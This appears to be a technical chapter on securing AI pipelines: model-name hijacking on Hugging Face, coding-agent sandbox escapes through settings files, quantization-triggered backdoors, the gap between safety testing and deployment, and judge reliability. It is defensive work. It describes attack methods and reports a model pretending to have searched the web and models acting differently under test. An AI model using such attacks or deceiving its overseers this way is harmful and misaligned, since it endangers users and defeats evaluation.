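On Hugging Face, the main public hub for AI models, a model's full name consists of an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that when an organization deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a different model under the old full name. Software that loaded the model by name would then download the replacement.

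If the original organization deletes its account, users get an error until someone takes over the name. If it first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so they keep working. When an attacker later registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model, without first seeing an error that might have warned them.

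Google's Vertex AI still listed models from deleted accounts as verified for deployment. Researchers registered the name of one deleted account and uploaded a model containing a hidden program that opened a remote connection. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names available to register.

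After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment. A daily scan could still miss an account name that an attacker registers between two scans, because the account would exist again by the next scan.

A developer can close the gap by specifying the exact commit when loading the model. Because Git uses digests as commit IDs, the attacker's replacement won't contain the approved commit, and loading fails. A branch name such as "main" doesn't offer this protection, because its owner can move it to new files. Developers also have to find every reference to a model, including those in default settings, example notebooks and documentation. (Whether test results for a model still hold after its settings change is a separate problem.)

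### Files that become dangerous outside a sandbox

A file that passes a check inside a sandbox can still do harm when a program outside reads it, even if the file hasn't changed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reports that leading coding agents are vulnerable in this way. For example, an agent might write a project settings file that names a command to run at startup. Nothing in the sandbox runs the command, so the file looks harmless. When the developer opens the project in an editor outside the sandbox, the editor might run the command with the developer's full permissions. The flaws in Claude Code's trust dialog also depended on project settings that took effect too early.

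A digest doesn't help here, because the content is the same and only the context has changed. The harness should treat everything that leaves the sandbox as untrusted input. It can make startup settings, git hooks and build scripts read-only inside the sandbox, or hold changes to them until a person reviews them. Either measure slows legitimate work on those files, but they are usually a small part of a project.

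### Pinning, signing and keeping a copy

Pinning means accepting only the version with a recorded digest. For an item that a pipeline uses repeatedly, the procedure is:

1. Download the item once, with everything it will need to download later, into storage that the item and its publisher can't write to.
2. Vet the stored copy.
3. Compute its digest and record it with the version, the source and the verdict.
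4. Before each use, compute the digest again. If it differs from the record, stop and don't download a replacement automatically.
5. When an update appears, repeat the first three steps and show the reviewer what has changed. Keep using the old version until the new one passes.

A pipeline can also pin an item without keeping a copy, by downloading it every time and comparing digests. This saves storage but fails when the publisher changes or removes the file, as the image dataset shows. A local copy keeps the pipeline working, but it can take hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and some licenses may not allow one.

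A signed release shows who published a file. The publisher computes the file's digest and signs it with a private key. The user gets the matching public key through a separate trusted route and uses it to check each release. Someone who buys an expired domain or registers an abandoned account name doesn't have the private key, so any file they substitute fails the check. But a publisher who turns malicious, or anyone who steals the key, can sign a harmful update. Old releases also still have valid signatures, so the pipeline should refuse to go back to an earlier version unless a person approves it.

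| What happens | Pinned digest | Signature alone | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger takes over the name | Blocks the new file | Blocks the new file | Keeps the old file |
| The publisher releases a harmful update | Blocks it until review | Accepts it | Keeps the old file |
| The publisher fixes a security flaw | Delays the fix until review | Accepts it at once | Delays the fix until review |
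| The source goes offline | Nothing to download | Nothing to download | Keeps working |
| The vetted version was already harmful | Accepts it | Accepts it | Keeps the harmful file |

The methods work best together. A valid signature can decide which updates are worth reviewing, while the digest decides which reviewed version may run.

Reviewing updates takes regular work. The 45 server packages from which Ameur and colleagues drew their sample published 1,856 stable releases in 21 months, or about two per package each month. A firm with ten such servers would have roughly 20 updates a month to review, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. If it reviewed them only once a month, a security fix would wait about two weeks on average. The firm can shorten this delay by reviewing urgent fixes sooner, but it should not skip the review, because an attacker can label a harmful update as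 urgent.

Pinning also preserves any mistake in the original check. Carlini and colleagues describe a related problem with Wikipedia. Its editors often remove malicious changes within minutes or hours, but many training datasets use copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the bad version stays in the copy after editors repair the live page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have affected 6.5 percent of English articles this way, ignoring defenses such as limits on how often an account may edit.

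One proposed defense is to hold each copy of a dataset for a day before release and include the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. In the data behind this proposal, about half of the bad edits that editors eventually caught were reversed within five minutes, and about 90 percent within a day. A short wait before adopting a new tool or model could help in the same way, because other users may discover a problem first. Security fixes are the main exception, since waiting leaves a known flaw unfixed.

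### A server that changes its answer

Developers can test how a pipeline handles repeated downloads with a server that returns one version on the first request and a different one afterwards. The pipeline should run the vetted script or nothing, ask for approval again if a tool has changed, discard the changed image and refuse the changed model. The server should also count requests, because an unexpected second download reveals the fault even when both versions are identical. Developers should then repeat the test with the server returning the same version each time, to confirm that valid items still pass, and with the server switched off, to find which parts of the pipeline still depend on it.

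## Applying test results to the model that is deployed

Pinning a model's files keeps its weights, the numbers learned in training, the same as when they were tested. The model can still behave differently in use, because its behavior also depends on how a server runs the weights and what the model reads. Many things can differ between a safety evaluation (the check) and deployment (the use): the checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), later fine-tuning, numerical precision, serving software, the system prompt, tools, safeguards and sampling settings. The gap between check and use can last months, since a company may test a model once and then serve it until a successor replaces it.

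### Which version the developer tested

Developers publish test results in system cards or model cards, but the tested version isn't always the released one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports evaluations of a "near-final release checkpoint", which may be almost identical to the final one or may come before a last round of training on refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, but the outside testers who examined the refusal policy received an early snapshot.

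Safeguards can also differ between testing and deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests for disallowed content that were run without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer, so the product should be safer than the model was in those tests. The opposite case is more dangerous, because results measured with filters don't apply to a customer who runs the model without them. Grok 4 Fast's API has input filters and a fixed safety reminder in the system prompt, so tests run through the API cover only deployments that keep both.

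A published score can also go out of date. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with the latest versions of its older models and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch. Sometimes the test setup is wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier run.

Test results don't carry over between models with different training, even within one family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve variants of the open model OLMo 3 and found that the variants other than Instruct gave unsafe answers more often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a small later fine-tune, so a team that fine-tunes a model has to measure that effect itself.

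### Quantized copies

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. People who make these copies usually check that the model is still capable and assume it still refuses the same requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of small models and number formats. In nine, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods.

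| Model and method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quantization method matters as much as the number of bits. With Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, judged refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Quantization can also make a model comply less often. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), a different 4-bit method reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama 3.2 3B complied with from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. The quantized model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognizing harm.

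To find the cause, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Their average effect on refusals was close to zero, while scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed refusals almost in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the specific pattern of errors, and a team can't predict it from file size or general quality. The team has to compare each quantized copy with its original. These experiments covered only three small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

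*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for medical tests. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7 percent of its accuracy on one set of medical questions, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent. Refusal rates varied far more among the original models, from 10.2 to 74.9 percent, so the choice of model mattered more than its precision.

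A server can also quantize the KV cache, the stored calculations that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it. This doesn't change the model files, so checking a digest of the weights won't detect it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B refused 37.5 percent of 320 harmful prompts with a full-precision cache and 38.4 percent with a 4-bit one. The rates are close because about 19 refusals turned into compliance while about 22 other prompts changed the opposite way. Many of these changes may be noise, since Kaya found that even 8-bit copies with almost unchanged likelihoods changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. But with a 2-bit cache, Mixtral's refusal rate fell to 6.6 percent.

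### Models built to misbehave after quantization

An attacker can exploit the rounding in quantization. Suppose quantization rounds every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.2. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves after quantization, then retrains it to behave well at full precision while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The published model passes its tests, but quantizing it restores the harmful version.

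*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed this with a model that wrote secure code 82.6 percent of the time at full precision and less than 3 percent of the time after 8-bit quantization. In *Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to the more complex formats used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally. They report a difference of up to 88.7 percentage points in insecure code across three models and nine formats. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes a newer training method for the same kind of attack.

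The user downloads exactly the file that a reviewer tested and creates the harmful version by converting it, so the attacker doesn't need to replace the file or take over an abandoned model name. The remedy is to convert the model first, test the converted file, and pin that file.

### One model name, many services

Many companies host the same open-weight models, which anyone can download. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers for one group of DeepSeek models in late 2025. They argue that customers should identify a service by its model variant, provider, interface, context length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. They didn't compare the quality of the answers, but other studies have.

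- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested Llama services deviated from the reference weights.
- The research group Epoch AI ran one model, GLM-4.6, through 15 providers and found significant differences in its scores on difficult science questions, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instabilities at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors.
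- The developer of the Kimi models found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the anomalous scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings.
- On the developer's own service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls in one test without a single formatting error. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes the model's tool calling as broken on a first attempt with the serving program vLLM.

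These comparisons measured accuracy, tool calls or identity, not refusals. Quantization can change refusals while accuracy holds steady, so similar accuracy at two providers is weak evidence that the model is equally safe at both.

A developer's own servers can introduce differences too. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers that August and September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer contexts, affecting 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations had not caught the problem.

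The clearest evidence that the serving setup can change rates of misbehavior comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. One of the behaviors was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test and production environments. Without those differences, the largest error across all behaviors would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was a separate sampling pipeline for tests, which they have since fixed.

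### Three changes to Claude Code

A product can also change around a model whose weights and servers stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
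- A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its answers short.

Users complained about worse coding rather than unsafe behavior, but an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may also lose its reasons for rejecting a risky action. Anthropic's evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problems. The new prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop on one test. Two internal experiments also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

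The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, can matter even more for agents. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found switching the harness changed coding scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A safety result for an agent therefore applies to the model and harness together. Recent models also often recognize tests and may behave differently in them than in real use, even when every setting matches.

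### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a team tests exactly the configuration it will deploy and sees no failures in n independent samples. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 samples and no failures, the bound is 0.3 percent, so the model could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, the team would need about 3 million samples without a failure. One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

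The bound holds only if the samples resemble real use. A thousand samples could come from 100 prompts with ten answers each. If some prompts almost always cause failures and the rest never do, the test effectively has only 100 independent samples, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

The bound also rises when the grader misses failures. If the grader detects a share s of all failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). In part of Kaya's study, the automatic judge flagged harmful content in 21.1 percent of replies, while human labelers found it in 38.3 percent. A grader that misses half of all failures would double the bound to about 6,000 per million.

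Testing a prompt once reveals little about whether it can produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Even if no single user repeats a request many times, a popular service receives similar requests from many people.

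### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate rare risks from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output. They convert this to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such high-scoring prompts are. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

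Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the harmful output once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability has gone from 10^−4 to 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method predicts that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about −1.69 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful output about 2 percent of the time.

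In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 2 percent could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent. The forecasts are accurate enough to decide which risks need more testing, but not to certify that a model is safe. The method also assumes that the deployed model will receive the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but real attackers adapt.

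Angell and colleagues measure rare failures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needs, and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer 50 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one fiftieth. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of hosted models don't have. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

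Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next answer. For behaviors whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84 percent of cases. For behaviors where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, their method was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit and proposes a method for estimating how often such rare events occur without access to a model's internals.

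### Keeping the result tied to the configuration

A team can tie a test result to a configuration much as a gateway ties an approval to a payment.

1. Record everything that was part of the test: digests of the weights and system prompt, the precision of the weights and cache, the serving software and hardware, the tools, the safeguards and the sampling settings. Add the test prompts and the grader.
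2. Compute a digest of this record and store the result under it. The deployment program refuses any configuration without an accepted result.
3. Decide in advance which changes void which results, so that nobody has to argue about it on release day.
4. After each change, run a fixed set of prompts through the old and new configurations, using the same route as real requests.
5. After release, grade a random sample of real conversations with the same grader.

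| What changes | What to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint, fine-tuning or quantized weights | The full safety evaluation |
| Cache precision, serving software, hardware or provider | The fixed set, including long answers and tool calls |
| System prompt, reasoning effort or sampling settings | The fixed set and tests of the affected behavior |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The agent tests, with the new tool available |
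| A safeguard removed or loosened | Tests of the whole system, including jailbreaks |

Some verdicts on the fixed set will change by chance, so the comparison should look at how many change in each direction. When Kaya compared Llama with its 4-bit copy on 400 prompts, only the original complied with 54 prompts and only the copy complied with 13. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance, whereas a split of 34 to 33 would mean little. If 10 percent of verdicts change at random, a set of 400 prompts can reliably reveal only shifts of more than about 3 percentage points. It will catch a collapse in refusals but not an increase in failures from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000.

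Live monitoring detects problems that the record doesn't contain, such as requests that go to the wrong server. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about eight affected ones. The team should therefore sample each type of server separately and regularly send the fixed prompts to each one. It should also keep the old measuring tools. OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the actual rates because it had changed its simulation pipeline in the meantime. Privacy also limits monitoring. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use, and excluded business customers.

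A customer who rents a model can't compute a digest of its weights but can test whether its behavior has changed. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compares a service's answers with stored answers from a trusted one, using five test prompts and 250 requests. The method detected most substitutions of one model for another. It can also raise an alarm when only the settings have changed, which is useful for checking whether a safety result still applies, because new settings may void it too.

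### Retesting at the pace of releases

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours just to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The Kimi developer's test suite for providers takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU hours. (The two companies count different chips, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

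Even the smaller suite is slow compared with the pace of product changes. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days in April 2026. If each version number was a release, running a 15-hour suite after every one would have taken 225 of the 240 hours in that period. Models change often too. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, a month after the company added them to the GPT-6 Astra card.

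A reasonable compromise is to run a few hundred prompts after every change, a longer suite each night, and the full evaluation whenever the weights change. Grouping small changes into one release requires fewer test runs but makes it harder to find which change caused a problem. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and tests the effect of individual lines by removing them. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans waiting periods and gradual rollouts.

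A gradual rollout limits how many people a missed fault affects if the team keeps the old configuration ready and can switch back quickly. Like other urgent security fixes, a filter against a jailbreak already in use shouldn't wait long, so the team can release it after the short test and run the longer suite afterwards.

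## Rechecking when check and use cannot be joined

Many systems offer no way to attach a condition to an action. An email server or a simple payment form carries out whatever request arrives, and the harness can't make the request depend on a fact that may have changed since it was checked. A pipeline that has to use such a system can check closer to the action, check more often, or limit the harm when a check is out of date.

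### How much a shorter window helps

The earlier estimate for the invoice assumed that changes arrive at random at a steady rate, here called r. To derive the general formula, divide a window of length w into n tiny slices. Each slice contains a change with a probability of about rw/n, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rw/n)^n. As the slices get smaller, this approaches e^(−rw). The chance of at least one change in the window is therefore

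P(change) = 1 − e^(−rw)

If changes occur on average once a minute, a 10-second window gives a 15 percent chance of a change between check and use. A window of 0.13 seconds, about what remained after the browser check described earlier, gives a 0.2 percent chance. For windows this short, the chance is roughly rw, the rate of change times the window length, so halving the window roughly halves the risk. Over 1,000 actions at about 0.2 percent each, the chance of at least one failure is about 89 percent.

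The window starts when the harness reads the data, not when the verdict arrives. If a model judge takes two seconds to assess a fresh copy of the page, the window lasts at least two seconds, and the risk is 3.3 percent. The last check should therefore be a quick comparison in ordinary code, even if a slower model made the first one. Changes also tend to cluster. A supplier who corrects an invoice often does so soon after sending it, so a rate averaged over the whole month would understate the risk during that period.

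None of this applies to an attacker who can time the change, for example with a web page that waits for the mouse pointer. An attacker may also be able to lengthen the window by slowing down the checking program, which is how the best-known scheme for repeated checks failed.

### Repeated file checks from 2004 to 2009

Dean and Hu's proof that repeated checks can't work assumes an attacker who wins every race. In the same paper, Dean and Hu proposed a defense against attackers who sometimes lose. The program calls access and open as usual, then repeats the pair k more times and confirms that every open call reached the same file. To read a secret file, the attacker has to show a harmless file to each access call and the secret one to each open call. That means swapping the files between every two neighboring calls, or 2k + 1 times in all. If the attacker wins each race with probability p,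 independently of the others, the chance of winning them all is

p^(2k + 1)

With k = 7 and a 10 percent chance of winning each race, the attacker's chance of success is 10^−15. Random delays between the calls were meant to stop the attacker from synchronizing with them. In a test with races that Dean and Hu deliberately made easy to win, the attack succeeded 99,992 times in 100,000 attempts without extra rounds, 43,479 times with one extra round and 550 times with five.

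A year later, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit: How to abuse atime* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) described an attack that defeated the scheme. The attacker gave the program a file name that led through a maze of nested directories. On Linux, the maze could contain about 80,000 directories, and following it could require reading more than 300 megabytes from disk. While the program waited for the disk, the attacker had time to swap the files. Unix also records when a program last followed a link, so the attacker could tell when each call began, despite the random delays.

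With k = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. With k = 1,000, it still succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. The formula was correct, but the attacker could push p close to 1, so even 2,001 races offered little protection. Calling access and open in random order didn't help either, because the attacker could find out which call was running. Hu later conceded that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme.

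Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008), in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, repaired the rechecking method by following the path one name at a time. The program repeats its checks on each name before moving to the next, so a long path no longer slows down any single check. They tested the repair against an unrealistically strong attacker by having the program announce each step to it. The table gives the expected time until such an attacker succeeds on the most vulnerable machine they tested.

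| Rounds that the attacker must win in a row | Local disk | Network disk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 9 | 53 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 | 951 years | 5.8 years |

With the originally recommended seven rounds, the attack on a local disk would take just over a month. These estimates assume that attackers can't consistently slow down the lookup of a single name. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) showed in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* that attackers can do this by filling the operating system's cache of file names with names chosen to collide.

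A safer method already existed, in which the program starts a helper process with only the user's rights, lets it open the file, and takes back the file descriptor. Borisov and colleagues timed this on Linux at 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for the repeated checks with k = 7 and 393 with k = 100. Tsafrir and colleagues object that the method doesn't work the same way on every Unix system. They also sketch a deterministic version of their own, in which the program opens each directory along the path and reads the permissions from the open object.

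An agent usually can't copy even the original scheme, because the scheme repeats the use as well as the check. Opening a file eight times is harmless, unlike sending a payment eight times. If the harness repeats only the check, an attacker who can tell which check is last needs to win only one race, however many checks came before.

### How often model judges contradict themselves

Repeating a check can also catch the checker's own mistakes. When the checker is a model, this works only if a second call can catch what the first one missed. Studies show that some model judges change their verdicts on identical input and others almost never do.

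Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judge models compare pairs of answers, repeating each comparison ten times with the same model version at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a reversal rate of 4.9 percent on one benchmark and 5.3 percent on another. The reversals came from a minority of close comparisons, where the rate was about 40 percent. Rates ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 percent across judges and benchmarks, so a team has to measure the rate for its own judge.

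Higher temperatures seem to make reversals more common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times per question at temperature 1, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority. Part of this came from showing the two answers in random order on each run, and the answers were deliberately close in quality. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.8 counts as good. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507.

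Those studies measured preferences between answers or ratings of quality. For safety labels, Larsen found that a Claude judge at its default temperature gave different labels to identical answers in 0.44 percent of pairs from one model and 3.61 percent from another. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a content-moderation judge at temperature 0.1 decided 100 contested cases 1,000 times each and never changed a decision, although its reasoning varied considerably in half of them. Running that judge again costs money and adds no information about whether the decision is right.

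If a judge's verdicts vary between calls, a blocked item may pass when the harness calls the judge again. Suppose the judge passes a borderline payment 40 percent of the time. If one pass in three independent calls is enough, the payment goes through 78 percent of the time. The harness should therefore store the first verdict with the item's digest, or decide in advance how many calls to make and how to combine the verdicts.

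A judge that repeats its verdicts can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts, but it was right on only 64.5 percent of questions with objectively correct answers. On another benchmark, it favored the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers reveals this bias, but repeating the same request doesn't.

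### When every call misses the same case

Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of bad payments, and a payment goes ahead only if every call passes it. With independent errors, three calls would all miss a bad payment 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that 5 percent of bad payments fool every call. To keep the overall miss rate at 10 percent, the judge must miss the other 95 percent of bad payments about 5.3 percent of the time. With n calls, the miss rate is then

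0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^n

| Calls that must all pass | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 5% fool every call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

The second call provides nearly all the benefit of repetition, while every further call adds false alarms. If each call independently blocks 5 percent of good payments, requiring all three calls to approve a payment blocks 14 percent. Letting the majority of three decide would block only 0.7 percent of good payments and miss 5.8 percent of bad ones, which is probably a better compromise. Under any of these rules, an attacker who finds a wording that fools every call gets through every time, because the wording, like a maze of directories, removes the attacker's chance of failure that the calculation relies on.

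A team can estimate the limit for its own judge by running it ten times on each of a few hundred known bad cases. The share that passes all ten times is roughly the miss rate that repetition can't reduce. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 calls matched the verdict of 50 calls with 95 percent probability on average, but this measures how quickly the judge's verdict settles, not whether it is correct.

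Using different models helps less than it may seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in a pair relate, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The set included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

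Kohli converts the shared errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

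A recheck that works differently from the first check should add more than another model's opinion. For the invoice, ordinary code can compare the account number with the one the supplier used last year, however persuasive the email about new bank details is. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that if a fixed rule and a model judge both have to pass an item, adding the judge can't increase the number of wrong approvals. If either is enough, an attacker who persuades the judge no longer has to satisfy the rule.

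### Limiting the harm of a missed change

If a recheck can still fail, the pipeline needs a safeguard that works after the failure. The four usual options act at different moments, which determines whether they suit irreversible actions.

| Fallback | What it does | Use for an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before effect | Gives someone time to cancel | Good, if someone looks during the delay |
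| Spending or action cap | Limits the total loss | Good, if each single action can do only limited harm |
| Check of the outcome | Finds the failure and stops further ones | Too late for the first action |
| Undo | Restores the earlier state | None |

A delay works only if the pending action stays fixed and someone can see and cancel it. The firm could schedule the 480-pound payment for the next morning and send the bookkeeper and the supplier's known contact a notice with the account number. The notice would probably expose a fraud that depends on the supplier not hearing about the new account. But the delay lengthens the window for accidental changes from seconds to many hours, so the harness has to check the budget and the approval again before the payment is sent. Delay is unsuitable for urgent actions, such as stopping a machine.

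A cap limits the total loss from a series of bad payments, though it doesn't make them less likely. The same system has to test the limit and make the payment in one step. The firm could give the agent its own bank account without an overdraft and put 500 pounds into it each month. Even if every other check fails, the agent can't spend more than the balance. But ten agents with such accounts could lose 5,000 pounds in a month, and an undetected fraud against one agent could take 6,000 pounds in a year. For other actions, the cap can be a number, such as 20 outside emails a day, but this offers little protection if one email can leak a password.

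A pipeline can undo an action only if it detects the mistake, has a record of the earlier state and can restore that state. A 1994 post on the security mailing list Bugtraq describes how each condition can fail when a privileged program creates a file and checks permission afterwards. Deleting the file may come too late to prevent damage. The program may have no record of whether the file already existed, and so no way to decide whether to delete it. The check may also find nothing wrong because the attacker has already switched the link back. An agent should therefore save the old value before it changes a record. The undo step also needs a commit guard, because restoring the old value would erase any edit a colleague may have made in the meantime.

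A check of the outcome should use a source that neither the agent nor the attacker can write to. For payments, the harness can compare the bank's statement with the approved amount and account. If the agent makes 20 payments a day, checking after each one lets the harness stop the agent after one faulty payment, whereas a fault can affect all 20 if the harness checks only at the end of the day.

For the invoice, the firm could combine a quick recheck, the separate account and a payment scheduled for the next morning. Undo and outcome checks are enough for mistakes that do no harm if they last a few minutes, such as a wrong label on an invoice. The agent shouldn't have permission to take an irreversible action, such as deleting the only backup, if a single mistake could do great harm and the system offers neither a delay nor an effective cap.

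Developers can test these fallbacks by assuming that every check has failed. In a test environment, they switch off the rechecks, let the agent send a series of bad payments, and measure how much money leaves before something stops the agent. The total should stay within the cap. They should also test cancelling a scheduled payment and undoing a change after a second person has edited the same record.
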